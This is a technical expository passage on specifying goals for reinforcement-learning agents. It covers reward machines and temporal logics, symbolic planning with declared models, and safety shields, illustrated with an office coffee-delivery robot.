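The usual translation first builds an automaton that may be in several states at once, then converts it into one that is always in exactly one state. Each stage can increase the size exponentially, so the result can be doubly exponential in the length n of the formula. The function 2^(2ⁿ), for example, is 256 for n = 3, 65,536 for n = 4 and more than 4 billion for n = 5.

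The formulas people write are usually far from this worst case. Brafman and colleagues say that the automata are mostly manageable in size, and Adalat and colleagues report that existing tools often build them in milliseconds because practical goals rarely nest many temporal operators. De Giacomo (2021), in *Reactive Synthesis, Planning and Reinforcement Learning in Linear Temporal Logic*, notes that formulas about the past cause only a single exponential blowup in the worst case.

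But some simple tasks require a lot of memory whatever translation is used. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a reward that depends on whether P was true exactly n steps ago. The agent has to remember the last n values of P, which have 2ⁿ possible combinations. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of errands when they can be done in any order. Alechina and Logan's machine for fetching coffee and mail has six states: one for each of the four possible sets of items collected, one for success and one for failure. With ten items it would need 1,026 states, and its product with the 100 cells would have 102,600 pairs.

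Adding rewards also multiplies the number of states. Suppose the manager attaches one reward to the delivery and another to keeping the plants intact. The two automata have three and two states, so the product has 3 × 2 × 100 = 600 states. The product is larger than before because the robot can now earn the delivery reward after breaking a plant. Brafman and colleagues prove that this construction has no redundant states if each automaton is as small as possible and the rewards must stay separate. A designer can therefore add a formula later without rebuilding the rest. The manager still has to choose numbers again, because the two amounts determine whether a quick delivery is worth a broken plant.

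### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to make the automaton itself the description of the task. In the definition from their later journal paper, a reward machine over propositions P, environment states S and actions A is a tuple

⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩

U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the initial state, and F is a set of terminal states outside U. δᵤ: U × 2^P → U ∪ F takes the current machine state and the set of true propositions and returns the next machine state. δᵣ: U → [S × A × S → ℝ] gives each machine state its own reward function. A *simple* reward machine instead returns a number for each machine state and set of true propositions. For the coffee task, U contains "no coffee" and "carrying", and F contains "delivered" and "failed".

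Because each machine state has a full reward function, the designer can reward behaviour by degrees, which a formula with a single reward for success can't do. For instance, the machine could subtract a small amount for every sharp turn the robot makes while carrying coffee, but not before, when it has nothing to spill.

A reward machine with one state can represent any Markov reward. With more states, reward machines can also represent rewards that distinguish between histories by a finite set of regular expressions. In principle, they can therefore track anything LDLf can express, which is more than LTLf can. They can't represent a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as the number of times the robot has visited a cell. Designers can draw a machine by hand or compute it from a formula, and some researchers generate machines with a planner or learn them from data.

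Someone who thinks reward is enough can accept all of this, because the reward hypothesis is compatible with adding memory to the state, and a learner with its own memory might discover the coffee bit without help. For tasks that end, the disagreement is mostly about whether people should supply the memory and show the learner what it means. De Giacomo would even put the memory in a separate component. In his design, a reasoning agent holds the temporal goal and sends rewards to a learning agent that sees only its own sensor features. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) also imposes LTLf and LDLf specifications on a reinforcement learner, which need not observe the facts that the formulas refer to.

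### Learning about every stage from one step

Ordinary Q-learning on the product uses only the machine state that the robot is actually in. The 2018 paper introduced an algorithm that uses all of them, called Q-learning for reward machines, or QRM. It keeps a separate table q_u for each non-terminal machine state u. After the robot moves from s to s′, QRM asks of every u which machine state u′ and reward r would have followed, and updates

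q_u(s, a) ← q_u(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max q_u′(s′, a′) − q_u(s, a) )

Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) is a later version of the same idea. It uses one table or neural network that takes the machine state u as an extra input, and it adds an imagined experience ⟨s, u, a, r, s′, u′⟩ for each u.

Suppose all table entries are 0, α = 0.5, and the robot moves right into the office without ever having found the coffee machine. Ordinary Q-learning updates the entry for moving right without coffee, which stays at 0. CRM also updates the entry for moving right with coffee. With coffee, the reward machine would have entered "delivered" and given a reward of 1, so this entry rises to 0.5, and the robot starts to learn the second half of the errand before completing the first.

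The imagined experience is accurate because the machine state doesn't affect how the robot moves. If a full cup made the robot slower, a step taken without coffee would give false information about a step with coffee, and the designer would have to put the coffee into the environment state. CRM also needs an off-policy learner, which can learn from experience its current policy didn't produce. Q-learning and many methods that train neural networks on stored experience can do this. The extra updates need no extra steps in the environment, but they take computing time. With the ten-item machine, each real step would produce 1,024 updates.

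Tabular QRM still converges to an optimal policy. The proof in the 2018 supplement is short because each QRM update is exactly a Q-learning update on the product MDP.

The hierarchical variant lacks this guarantee. It trains a short policy, called an option, for each transition between states of the reward machine, and a higher-level policy chooses which option to run. Suppose the building has two coffee machines. One is 3 steps from the robot and 12 from the office, and the other is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the office. The option for the transition from "no coffee" to "carrying" learns to reach coffee as quickly as possible, so it goes to the nearer machine. The whole errand then takes 15 steps and is worth 0.23, while using the other machine would take 9 steps and be worth 0.43. The higher-level policy can't correct this mistake because it has only one option for fetching coffee.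 QRM and CRM avoid the mistake because the value they learn for picking up coffee at a given machine includes the value of everything that follows.

### The experiments of 2018 and 2022

In their 2018 experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this difference in two discrete domains, where QRM reached optimal policies and hierarchical methods settled on worse ones. In a third domain with a continuous state space, they combined QRM with neural networks, and this combination found better policies faster than the hierarchical methods.

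The 2022 journal paper compared more methods on more tasks. One test had ten tasks in a grid world similar to Minecraft. They ranged in difficulty from getting wood and using a toolshed to getting a gem, which required wood, a workbench, iron, a toolshed and an axe. The researchers ran each method six times on each of ten random maps, for about 1.5 million training steps. In the other test, the agent moved around a box of bouncing coloured balls and had to touch them in a given order, in some tasks without touching any other colour. In both tests, the agent learned either a separate policy for each task or a single policy for all ten.

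The researchers compared CRM, the hierarchical variant and ordinary learning on the product MDP, each with and without reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress through the machine. In Alechina and Logan's summary, ordinary learning on the product was often sufficient for simple tasks, while CRM needed significantly fewer samples on complex tasks with many subtasks. Because the ordinary learner also received the machine state, the comparison measures the benefit of using the machine's structure, not the benefit of having a machine at all.

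### Goals beyond finite automata

Later researchers have tried to remove limits on what a reward machine can express, including its limited ability to count. A finite machine can check that a robot returns three borrowed tools, but it can't check that the robot returns as many tools as it borrowed if that number has no upper bound. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters for such tasks. Pushdown reward machines, which Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues presented at the KR conference in 2025, add a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first one out. With a stack, a machine can check that a robot unloads any number of boxes in the reverse of the order in which it loaded them. Alechina and Logan explain that a stack covers the context-free languages, and that two counters are enough for any problem a Turing machine can represent. But the contents of a stack or counter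 can grow without limit, so the product may no longer have a fixed, finite number of states.

LTLf is also limited to yes-or-no propositions. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, consider a warehouse robot that has to reach a particular box of limited weight. In their logic, a condition inside the formula can be

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10

Here (x, y) is the robot's position, (x₀, y₀) is the box's position and i is the box's identifier. An LTLf user could replace the whole condition with a proposition "at the right box", but a programmer would then have to write separate code to decide when it is true. Olivieri and colleagues use a standard solver to evaluate the condition, so a new box or weight limit needs only new constants. They use only a part of the logic that can still be translated into finite automata. Their approach therefore helps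 mainly by putting the numbers in the formula, where people and the learner can use them, and less by letting a designer distinguish more runs.

The learner benefits because it can use hindsight experience replay, which also stores a failed attempt to reach one point as a successful attempt to reach the point where it ended. The technique requires goals with coordinates that the learner can change, and a bare proposition has none. In experiments on continuous control, Olivieri and colleagues got better results by combining the technique with CRM than by using CRM alone.

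LTLf also has no direct measure of real time. It can express "deliver within 90 seconds of picking up the coffee" only if every step takes the same known time, so that a fixed number of steps stands for 90 seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) puts time intervals on its operators and uses inequalities over measured quantities such as speed. It also assigns a robustness score, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. If coffee must stay above 60 degrees and its lowest temperature is 65, the score is 5. For two conditions joined by "and", the score is the lower of their two scores.

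Earlier learning methods often used this score as the reward. Because the score depends on the whole history, these methods had to either add past states to the current one, which becomes impractical for long tasks, or accept only some kinds of formula. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) translate any STL formula into an automaton with a clock. The memory is a list of automaton positions with their clock readings, and including this list in the state makes the rewards Markov. They state that any policy with the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. In their simulations, the method learned faster than earlier ones and satisfied long formulas more often.

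Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, object to translating whole formulas into automata, because the automata can be too large for people to recognise the task in them. They use a small reward machine for the stages of the task and short STL formulas for the events that trigger its transitions. An event can then be "the car has kept a safe distance for the last few seconds", which can't be determined from a single state. They also run several machines in parallel and add up their weighted rewards. They demonstrate the approach on a key-and-door task in a grid, on balancing a pole and on simulated highway driving. The designer has to choose the stages and weights by hand, which is part of the work that translation was meant to save.

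Rewards based on ordinary LTLf are sparse, so a robot that nearly succeeds receives no more than one that never moves. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) addresses this with monitors that use a version of LTLf with numerical truth values and produce a graded reward throughout the run.

### Several agents with their own goals

A reward machine for one agent treats all other agents as part of the environment. Cyrus Neary and colleagues adapted reward machines to cooperating agents in 2021, but agents may also have conflicting goals. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli give each agent its own LTLf formula and a required probability, for example "reach the target without a collision in at least 90% of runs". They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can improve its chances by changing only its own policy.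 Only one chosen agent must meet its required probability at that equilibrium, but the other agents' formulas still determine how they behave.

This makes it possible to ask what an agent can achieve among others that pursue their own interests. Many earlier logics for groups of agents are used to ask what an agent can guarantee whatever the others do, which can be too pessimistic when the others have no reason to obstruct the agent.

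The method builds an automaton for each formula and runs them side by side, so a product state contains the environment state, every automaton's state and the elapsed time. Two coffee robots on the 10 by 10 grid would have 100 × 100 × 4 × 4 = 160,000 combinations of positions and automaton states. With a limit of 50 moves per episode, or 51 possible times, the total is about 8.2 million. After training, Adalat and colleagues fix the policies and use fresh runs to put confidence bounds on each agent's probability of success. They also search for a better policy for each agent to check whether the result is close to an equilibrium. If the method finds no equilibrium that meets the threshold, one may still exist, because ruling it out could require checking every possible equilibrium. They tested the approach on eight games.

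## The view that an agent should plan with a declared model

With a reward machine, the manager can state a new errand precisely, but the robot still has to train for it. Advocates of planning would describe the robot's actions once and have a program work out the behaviour for each goal. The office robot in Boutilier and colleagues' survey illustrates how much work this could save. Its world has six features: its location (five rooms), the tidiness of the lab (five levels) and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. The robot has seven actions, such as picking up mail and tidying the lab. If a goal fixes the value of at least one feature and can leave the others open, there are 6 × 6 × 3⁴ − 1 = 2,915 possible goals, and a planner uses the same seven action descriptions for all of them.

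This separation of knowledge from its use is central to *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto from a 2022 workshop. People can correct one fact without changing the program that reasons with it, and the program can justify its conclusions. A medical system, for example, might report that it didn't prescribe an effective drug because the patient is allergic to its class. Some researchers go further and hold that every generally intelligent agent needs explicit symbolic knowledge. Delgrande and colleagues treat that as an open question, and the case for planning coffee errands with a declared model doesn't depend on the answer.

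Planning with a declared model has drawbacks. Reasoning from general statements can be slow. For example, a dedicated shortest-path algorithm finds a route faster than logical inference from the definition of a shortest path. The statements are also often incomplete or wrong, and somebody has to supply them.

### The frame problem

A logical description of an action has to cover what the action leaves unchanged. In the situation calculus, a logic of action that John McCarthy introduced in the 1960s, s₀ is the initial situation and do(a, s) is the situation that results from taking action a in situation s. A fluent is a fact that can differ between situations, such as carrying(coffee, s). Suppose the robot picks up the coffee and moves to the office. If the axiom for moving describes only how the robot's location changes, it doesn't follow that the robot still has the coffee.

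A modeller could add an axiom for every action and every feature that it leaves unchanged. Boutilier and colleagues' robot has seven actions and six features, which make 42 pairs. The action changes the feature in only nine of those pairs, so the modeller would have to write 33 axioms for the rest. The frame problem is how to avoid writing such a list.

STRIPS avoids it by leaving every fact that an action doesn't add or delete as it was. This works when the state is a complete list of facts, but a robot that doesn't know whether a door is locked has no complete list. Ray Reiter's solution of 1991 works with incomplete knowledge as well. The modeller writes one axiom for each fluent, covering every way in which it can become true and every way in which it can stop being true:

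carrying(coffee, do(a, s)) ↔ [a = pickup(coffee) ∧ ∃p (at(robot, p, s) ∧ at(coffee, p, s))] ∨ [carrying(coffee, s) ∧ a ≠ putdown(coffee)]

After action a, the robot is carrying the coffee if and only if a was picking it up and the robot and the coffee were in the same place, or the robot was already carrying it and a was not putting it down. This is a successor-state axiom. A move is neither a pickup nor a putdown, so it doesn't change whether the robot has the coffee.

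Six such axioms, one per feature, replace the whole list. If an engineer later gives the robot a bell to ring, the coffee axiom stays the same. But the axiom is correct only if it covers everything that can change whether the robot has coffee. If it omits the possibility that a colleague takes the cup in the corridor, the robot will go on concluding that it has coffee after the cup is gone.

### Adding chance and utility

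Reiter's axiom assumes that actions always work. Poole (2013), in *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I*, which dates from a conference in 1996, combined such axioms with probabilities and utilities. He kept the logic deterministic and put all the uncertainty into separate random choices. Adapted from his rules for carrying a key, the coffee axiom becomes

carrying(coffee, do(a, s)) ↔ [a = pickup(coffee) ∧ ∃p (at(robot, p, s) ∧ at(coffee, p, s)) ∧ pickup_succeeds(s)] ∨ [carrying(coffee, s) ∧ a ≠ putdown(coffee) ∧ a ≠ pickup(coffee) ∧ keeps_carrying(coffee, s)]

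The two new facts are random, with probabilities that the modeller supplies. A possible world w fixes the outcome of every random choice, so a plan has one definite result in each world. The expected utility of a plan is the average over worlds:

EU(plan) = Σ p(w) · u(w, plan), over all worlds w

Poole's robot has to find a key and get into a lab. It earns 1,000 for reaching the lab, loses 1,000 for falling down the stairs, and adds whatever is left of an initial 200 units of resources. The lab door is locked with probability 0.9. The key is in room 101 with probability 0.7 if the door is locked and 0.2 if it isn't, so the overall probability that it is there is 0.65. The robot has an unreliable sensor for the key, and its plan can depend on the reading. For example, the robot can pick up the key if the sensor detects it in room 101 and try room 123 otherwise.

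Each time the robot passes the stairs, it falls with probability 0.1. Poole's sample plan takes the direct route past the stairs to room 101, which uses 10 units, and then a safe detour to the lab door, which uses 70. If the robot finds the key in room 101 and nothing goes wrong, the utility is 1,090. If it falls on the way there, the utility is −810. Suppose the key is certainly in room 101 and only the stairs can cause trouble. The sample plan then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1,090 + 0.1 × (−810) = 900. A safe detour to room 101 uses 100 units instead of 10 but guarantees a utility of 1,000, so the robot should avoid the stairs both times. The goal "be in the lab" would not be enough to choose between the plans, because both can reach it.

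Poole also dropped preconditions, so the robot may attempt any action at any time. A robot often can't know whether a precondition holds, but it may be confident enough to try. His framework assigns utility only to the final situation, so it can't handle a task that never ends, and anything that lowers utility along the way must be recorded in the state, as the resources are here.

Boutilier and colleagues, whose survey first appeared in 1999, instead used the MDP as the common framework, with rewards that accumulate at each step. The main obstacle was the size of the MDPs. Their small office example has 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states, so a full table of transition probabilities has 160,000 entries per action, or 1.12 million for all seven actions. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states and quadruples the number of entries in each table.

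A factored MDP is much smaller because it stores the probabilities feature by feature. When the robot hands over the coffee, whether it still has coffee depends only on its location and on whether it had coffee before, so ten numbers cover the 5 × 2 combinations. The model stays small if each feature has only a few direct influences, as in most descriptions people write by hand.

People can also supply part of the plan. In DTGolog, which Boutilier, Reiter, Mikhail Soutchanski and Sebastian Thrun presented in 2000, a programmer writes a program in the situation calculus and leaves some choices open. One instruction might be "while anyone is waiting for coffee, choose one of them and deliver it". The interpreter fills in the choices that give the highest expected utility. With five people waiting, there are 120 orders of delivery, far fewer than the possible sequences of individual moves. But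 the interpreter can't improve on the program's outline, so if carrying two cups at once would be better, the programmer has to allow for it.

### One value for many states

Ordinary dynamic programming computes a separate value for each state. In 2001, Boutilier, Reiter and Bob Price showed how to compute a single value for all the states that satisfy a formula. They worked with first-order MDPs, whose descriptions use variables for objects, so the same description covers an office with any number of cups.

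Symbolic dynamic programming relies on regression, which takes a condition that should hold after an action and finds the condition that must hold before it. Successor-state axioms make this mechanical, because each one replaces a fact about do(a, s), the situation that results from doing action a in situation s, with facts about s.

Suppose the goal is to have some cup in the office, ∃c in(c, office, s), not counting a cup in the robot's gripper. Let the value of a state be the highest probability of reaching the goal within a given number of steps. With no steps left, the value is 1 if the goal holds and 0 otherwise.

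We can regress the goal through the action of putting down cup c, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the cup stuck in the gripper. After a success, some cup is in the office exactly when one was already there or the robot was in the office holding c. After a failure, some cup is in the office exactly when one was already there. So if no cup is there yet and the robot is in the office holding one, the value with one step left is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This holds whichever cup the robot has and wherever the other cups are.

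A second round of regression gives the last column of this table. Moves again succeed with probability 0.9.

| Class of states | No steps left | One step left | Two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some cup is in the office | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No cup is there, but the robot is in the office holding one | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| No cup is there, but the robot is in the next cell holding one | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
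| All other states | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten cups and 100 cells give more than 10²² individual states, but the table still has four rows, as it would with a thousand cups.

The method works less well for other goals. If every cup must be in the office, the value depends on how many are still missing, so the number of classes grows with the number of cups. The formulas also get longer in each round, and the program has to simplify them and recognise when two are equivalent. Researchers still try to solve a whole class of problems at once. Delgrande and colleagues describe work on generalised planning, in which the solution is a program with branches and loops that works for every problem in the class.

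### PPDDL and RDDL

Planning researchers needed a common format for problems with uncertain actions so that they could compare their programs. Håkan Younes and Michael Littman designed PPDDL, a probabilistic extension of PDDL, for a planning competition in 2004. To add the 10% chance of a failed move to the earlier PDDL action, an author only has to change its effect:

```
:effect (probabilistic 0.9
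          (and (at ?to)
               (not (at ?from))
               (when (machine ?to) (has-coffee))))
```

The listed effects occur with probability 0.9. PPDDL assigns the remaining 0.1 to no change.

Specifying probabilities separately for each action becomes awkward when many things can change at once. Poole gives the example of a robot that waits while n facts each change or persist independently. A list of joint outcomes needs 2ⁿ entries, over a million for 20 facts, whereas the number of rules for individual facts grows only in proportion to n. PPDDL reduces this problem by allowing several independent probabilistic effects in one action, but the modeller still has to repeat those effects in every action during which the facts might change.

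RDDL, which Scott Sanner developed for the 2011 competition, is organised by fact instead. For each fact, the author writes one expression for its next value. If the robot can spill its coffee at any time, the expression might be:

```
has-coffee' = if (has-coffee ^ ~deliver) then Bernoulli(0.99)
              else if (pickup ^ at-machine) then Bernoulli(0.9)
              else KronDelta(false);
```

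The prime marks the next step, and Bernoulli(0.99) is true with probability 0.99. This is close to a successor-state axiom with probabilities. It suits problems such as traffic control, where cars keep arriving whatever the controller does and many lights can change at once.

### Planning without the probabilities

The winner of the 2004 competition ignored the probabilities when it planned. FF-Replan, by Sungwook Yoon, Alan Fern and Robert Givan, turns the problem into a classical one and gives it to FF, a fast classical planner. It follows the plan until something unexpected happens, then plans again from the new state. Removing chance in this way is called determinisation. One version keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. Another turns each outcome into a separate action, as if the agent could choose which one occurs.

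This works well for the coffee robot's ordinary moves. When a move fails, the robot stays in the same cell and the rest of the plan still works. The ten-step route takes 10 / 0.9 = 11.1 moves on average and the fourteen-step route takes 15.6, so the shorter plan is also the better policy.

FF-Replan fails when an error can't be undone. Suppose a robot can make a delivery by a ten-step route past a staircase, where it falls with probability 0.2 and can't get up, or by a fourteen-step route with no such danger. If the planner keeps only the most likely outcome of each action, its model contains no falls. If it treats each possible outcome as a separate action it can choose, no sensible plan includes the fall. Both versions choose the ten-step route, so the robot delivers on 80% of runs instead of 100%. After a fall, FF-Replan searches for a plan from the bottom of the stairs and finds none.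 The chance that the robot completes ten such errands without falling is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

In 2007, Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux argued that replanning was good enough for many competition problems. FF-Replan's victory is therefore better evidence about those problems than about whether planners need probabilities.

Searching with the true probabilities avoids the mistake. Heuristic search algorithms such as LAO\* start with optimistic estimates, explore the states that the most promising policy can reach, and correct each estimate by averaging over the possible outcomes. If the objective is the probability of delivery, the estimate falls to 0.8 for the short route and stays at 1 for the long route. Such algorithms can ignore parts of the building that no promising policy leads to.

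Monte Carlo tree search, which MuZero runs on a learned model, can also run on a declared one. The search samples outcomes according to the stated probabilities, so about 200 of every 1,000 simulated trips past the stairs end in a fall. PROST, a planner by Thomas Keller and Patrick Eyerich, won the 2011 competition with this kind of search. But sampling easily misses rare disasters. If the robot falls once in 1,000 trips, there is about a 90% chance that 100 simulated trips will include no falls.

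### Plans that guide a learner

All these planners need a model detailed enough to act on. Many researchers prefer to declare a rough model and let the robot learn the details. *A Survey of Knowledge-based Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Zhang and Sridharan, 2020) distinguishes two ways of combining logic with probability. A unified representation, such as Poole's, expresses both in one language but requires a lot of computation. A linked representation uses logic for high-level knowledge and numbers for the details near the sensors and motors. It is faster, but the system can draw false conclusions if it passes a probable fact to the logical part as if it were certain.

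In *PEORL* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2018), a planner produces a sequence of symbolic actions, and the agent learns an option, or short policy, for each one by trial and error. As the agent carries out the plan, it estimates how much reward each symbolic action brings. The planner adds up these estimates to measure the plan's quality, then looks for a better plan. Actions that the agent hasn't tried start with a very high estimate, which raises the estimated quality of plans that include them. The process stops when the planner can't find a better plan. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the final plan is always the best possible.

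PEORL was tested on a simulated taxi that picks up and drops off a passenger on a 5 by 5 grid. The taxi loses 1 point for each move and 10 for an improper pick-up or drop-off, and gains 20 for a successful drop-off. On ten random configurations, PEORL scored higher than Q-learning and a hierarchical learner with hand-written options. It never lost points for improper actions, because the symbolic model ruled them out. But a planner with no learning scored highest, because the shortest plan was also the optimal one. PEORL tried longer plans before returning to the shortest after about 1,000 episodes.

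Yang and colleagues then added a reward of 30 for completing the trip after visiting one particular cell. The planner never went there because nothing in its model made the detour useful, and the two learners without a planner didn't discover the reward either. PEORL discovered it with some help from its symbolic description, which already included a fact that recorded visits to that cell, though not the reward for them.

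A successor called SDRL works with images as well as symbols. Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that its planner schedules subtasks, its controller learns to carry them out from data, and its meta-controller evaluates them. Its tests included the taxi problem and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

Plans can also limit what a learner tries. Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone (2016), in *A Synthesis of Automated Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient, Robust Decision-Making*, compute a set of reasonable plans from a simple model without probabilities or costs. In each state, the learner may choose only among the actions that these plans contain. In the staircase example, if the planner keeps every plan of up to 15 steps, the learner can try both routes and discover that the shorter one is dangerous, but it won't explore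 the far end of the building.

Leonetti and colleagues tested the method on a service robot in an office building at the University of Texas at Austin. The robot often failed with planning alone, and often couldn't complete its tasks in a reasonable time with reinforcement learning alone. With the combined method and the same model, it quickly learned to carry out all the tasks, kept improving, and adapted when the environment changed. Success on a physical robot is stronger evidence for the approach than success on a grid, because real doors and corridors differ from the model in ways that the researchers didn't choose.

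### Reward machines generated from plans

In PEORL, the rewards come from the environment, but an action model can also produce them, so that people need only state a goal. Illanes, Yan and colleagues, in *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents that people could easily give new tasks and that could learn them from less experience. They turned a planner's plan into a reward machine and used it to train a high-level controller that chooses among options. *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020) developed this way of defining goals and producing rewards automatically.

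An agent that follows a single plan may miss a better way to reach the goal. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a Minecraft-like world in which the agent can build a bridge by taking either wood and iron to a factory or wood and grass to a toolshed. The quicker option depends on where the agent starts. Illanes and colleagues had already found that partial-order plans, which fix the order of two actions only where it matters, worked better than plans with a complete order. A partial-order plan lets the agent collect wood and iron in either order, but still commits it to the iron bridge.

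Varricchione and colleagues therefore build a reward machine from all the partial-order plans for a goal. Each machine state records the sequence of planning states so far, for example "nothing, then wood, then wood and grass". The machine changes state when the agent completes the next action of any plan. The reward is −1 on every step until the agent reaches the goal, so finishing sooner gives a higher total reward. Varricchione and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this machine is at least as good as an optimal policy for a machine built from any single plan. The policy also reaches the goal in the fewest possible steps if the planning description is "adequate", which means roughly that the fastest way to the goal passes through the stages of one of the plans.

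The experiments covered three tasks: build a bridge, collect gold, and collect either gold or a gem. The first two tasks each had two partial-order plans, which allowed four complete orders of actions. The third had three partial-order plans and seven complete orders. For each task, the researchers generated ten maps of 41 by 41 cells. On every map, they trained one agent with the full machine and one with the machine for each single plan, for 10 million steps each. Every 10,000 steps, they tested the agents from five fixed starting positions.

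In all three tasks, the agents with the full machine ended with higher median rewards than the agents with single plans, but took longer to reach them, particularly in the gold-or-gem task. On one map for that task, the agents with the full machine and the gem plan each reached the gem in 60 steps, and the agent with the rope-bridge plan reached gold in 63. The agent with the iron-bridge plan still couldn't complete the task after 10 million steps.

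The researchers combined the results of all single-plan agents, including those whose plan suited the map badly. The experiments therefore show that committing to a plan without knowing the map hurts performance. For someone who already knows the best plan, the full machine takes longer to train and doesn't improve final quality. The number of plans can also grow exponentially with the number of actions in the description, and Varricchione and colleagues suggest using a varied sample of plans then.

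### When the declared model is wrong

Leonetti and colleagues say that plans fail because the modeller overlooked details, the model represents effects incorrectly, or its assumptions turn out to be false. The harm depends on what the model gets wrong and whether the agent can learn.

A model with a slightly wrong probability may still produce the right plan. In Poole's example, a robot in room 101 with the key can reach the lab door by going past the stairs, which uses 50 units, or by a safe detour, which uses 70. A fall lowers utility by nearly 2,000 units, so the detour is better whenever the chance of a fall is above about 1%. The true chance is 10%. A modeller who estimated 5% would still choose the detour, but an estimate of 0.5% would send the robot past the stairs.

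Leaving penalties out of the model does more harm to an agent that only plans. Yang and colleagues' second test problem was a 20 by 20 grid with a door. Some cells contained bumpers, which the symbolic model didn't include. The agent lost 15 or 30 points for entering a cell with a bumper and 1 point for an ordinary cell. To open the door, it had to grab the knob and push with a force from 20 to 39 on a scale from 0 to 60, and it lost 10 points for each failed attempt. Over 1,000 episodes, the planner without learning did worse than both PEORL and Q-learning. It took the shortest route, through the bumpers, and although it could replan after failing to open the door, it never got better at opening it. PEORL learned to avoid the bumpers and use the right force. The same kind of planner had been the best agent in the first taxi test, where the model left out nothing that mattered.

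An outdated fact is easier to handle if the modeller marks it as an assumption. Leonetti and colleagues' robot assumes that a door is open unless it has evidence that the door is closed. When it learns that a door closes automatically, it withdraws the conclusion without contradiction. Because the default is optimistic, the robot also tries routes that a more cautious model would rule out.

A learner can't easily correct a model that leaves out the best solution. If the planner in the staircase example keeps only plans of up to 12 steps, it excludes the safe 14-step route, and the robot can't learn that route however long it trains within those plans. Similarly, if the description of the bridge task omits grass, the reward machine has no path for a rope bridge, so the agent learns to build iron bridges even where a rope bridge would be quicker. Varricchione and colleagues' guarantee doesn't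 cover this case, and their experiments used only adequate descriptions.

Designers can allow longer plans or treat the model as advice that the learner may override, but the learner then has more to explore. Yu and colleagues point to methods that use incorrect and incomplete symbolic models to guide learning on long tasks with rare rewards, and to others that learn the action model from experience.

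## The view that a learned policy needs a verified guard

A model that is too rough to plan with may still show which moves are dangerous. The office robot has to learn which corridors get crowded and how its wheels behave in order to deliver coffee quickly, but it needs only the plants' positions and the ways in which a move can go wrong to keep off them. Supporters of a verified guard would let the robot learn to deliver from reward, and enforce the limits with a separate component that engineers can check. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a self-driving car. Its makers know in advance that it must keep to its lane, stop at red lights and obey the speed limit, but the car can learn how to make the journey both quick and smooth.

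A guard blocks risky moves from the first step of training, whereas a learner discovers a penalty by incurring it. A guard can also give safety absolute priority, which no reward can represent, by removing the risky moves and leaving the reward to rank the rest. Its guarantee holds whatever algorithm trains the policy, which matters when the policy is a neural network that nobody can inspect.

### From a formula to permitted actions

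The best-known guard is the shield, which engineers compute before training from a safety formula and a rough model of the environment. A safety formula states that something bad never happens, so a finite part of a run is enough to prove a violation. G ¬plant is a safety formula, but F office is not, because a robot that hasn't reached the office after a thousand steps may still get there. Alechina and Logan's *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields* restricts formulas to "and", "or", X and G, with "not" only directly in front of propositions.

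Alshiekh and colleagues' main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for three seconds to limit wear. The agent gets more reward when the heater uses less energy.

A program translates the formula into a safety automaton, whose states record how recently the valve switched. The engineers supply the abstract model, a second automaton that needs no probabilities and accepts every sequence of actions and observations that could occur in the real system. For the tank, the model specifies that the level rises by 0 to 2 litres each second with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 litre with the valve closed.

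The two automata together define a game. In each turn, the agent chooses an action and the environment chooses any outcome the model allows. The agent loses if the run ever leaves the safe states. To solve the game, a program starts with all the safe states and deletes those in which every action could lead out of the set. Each round of deletions can leave other states without a safe action, so the program repeats the step until there are no more states to delete. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever whatever the environment does.

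Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds. In that time six litres could flow in and none flow out, which would bring the tank to 100. The program therefore deletes the states on this path, and the finished shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

In each state, the shield permits an action if and only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, since every action it forbids would risk a violation in some environment consistent with the model, whatever the agent did afterwards.

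The tank game has 602 states, and a computer builds the shield in less than a second. Shields for long formulas are harder to build. Alechina and Logan explain that the safety automaton, like the automata for LTLf, can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The size of the game is the automaton's size multiplied by the model's, although solving the game takes only linear time in that size. Engineers can keep the model small by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. The coffee robot's shield needs the robot's cell but not its coffee bit, so it needs only 100 states instead of 200. Shielding is also harder when the agent can't observe the full state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* notes that the underlying problem then takes exponential time in the worst case, though solvers for logical formulas often work well in practice.

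### Filtering choices or correcting them

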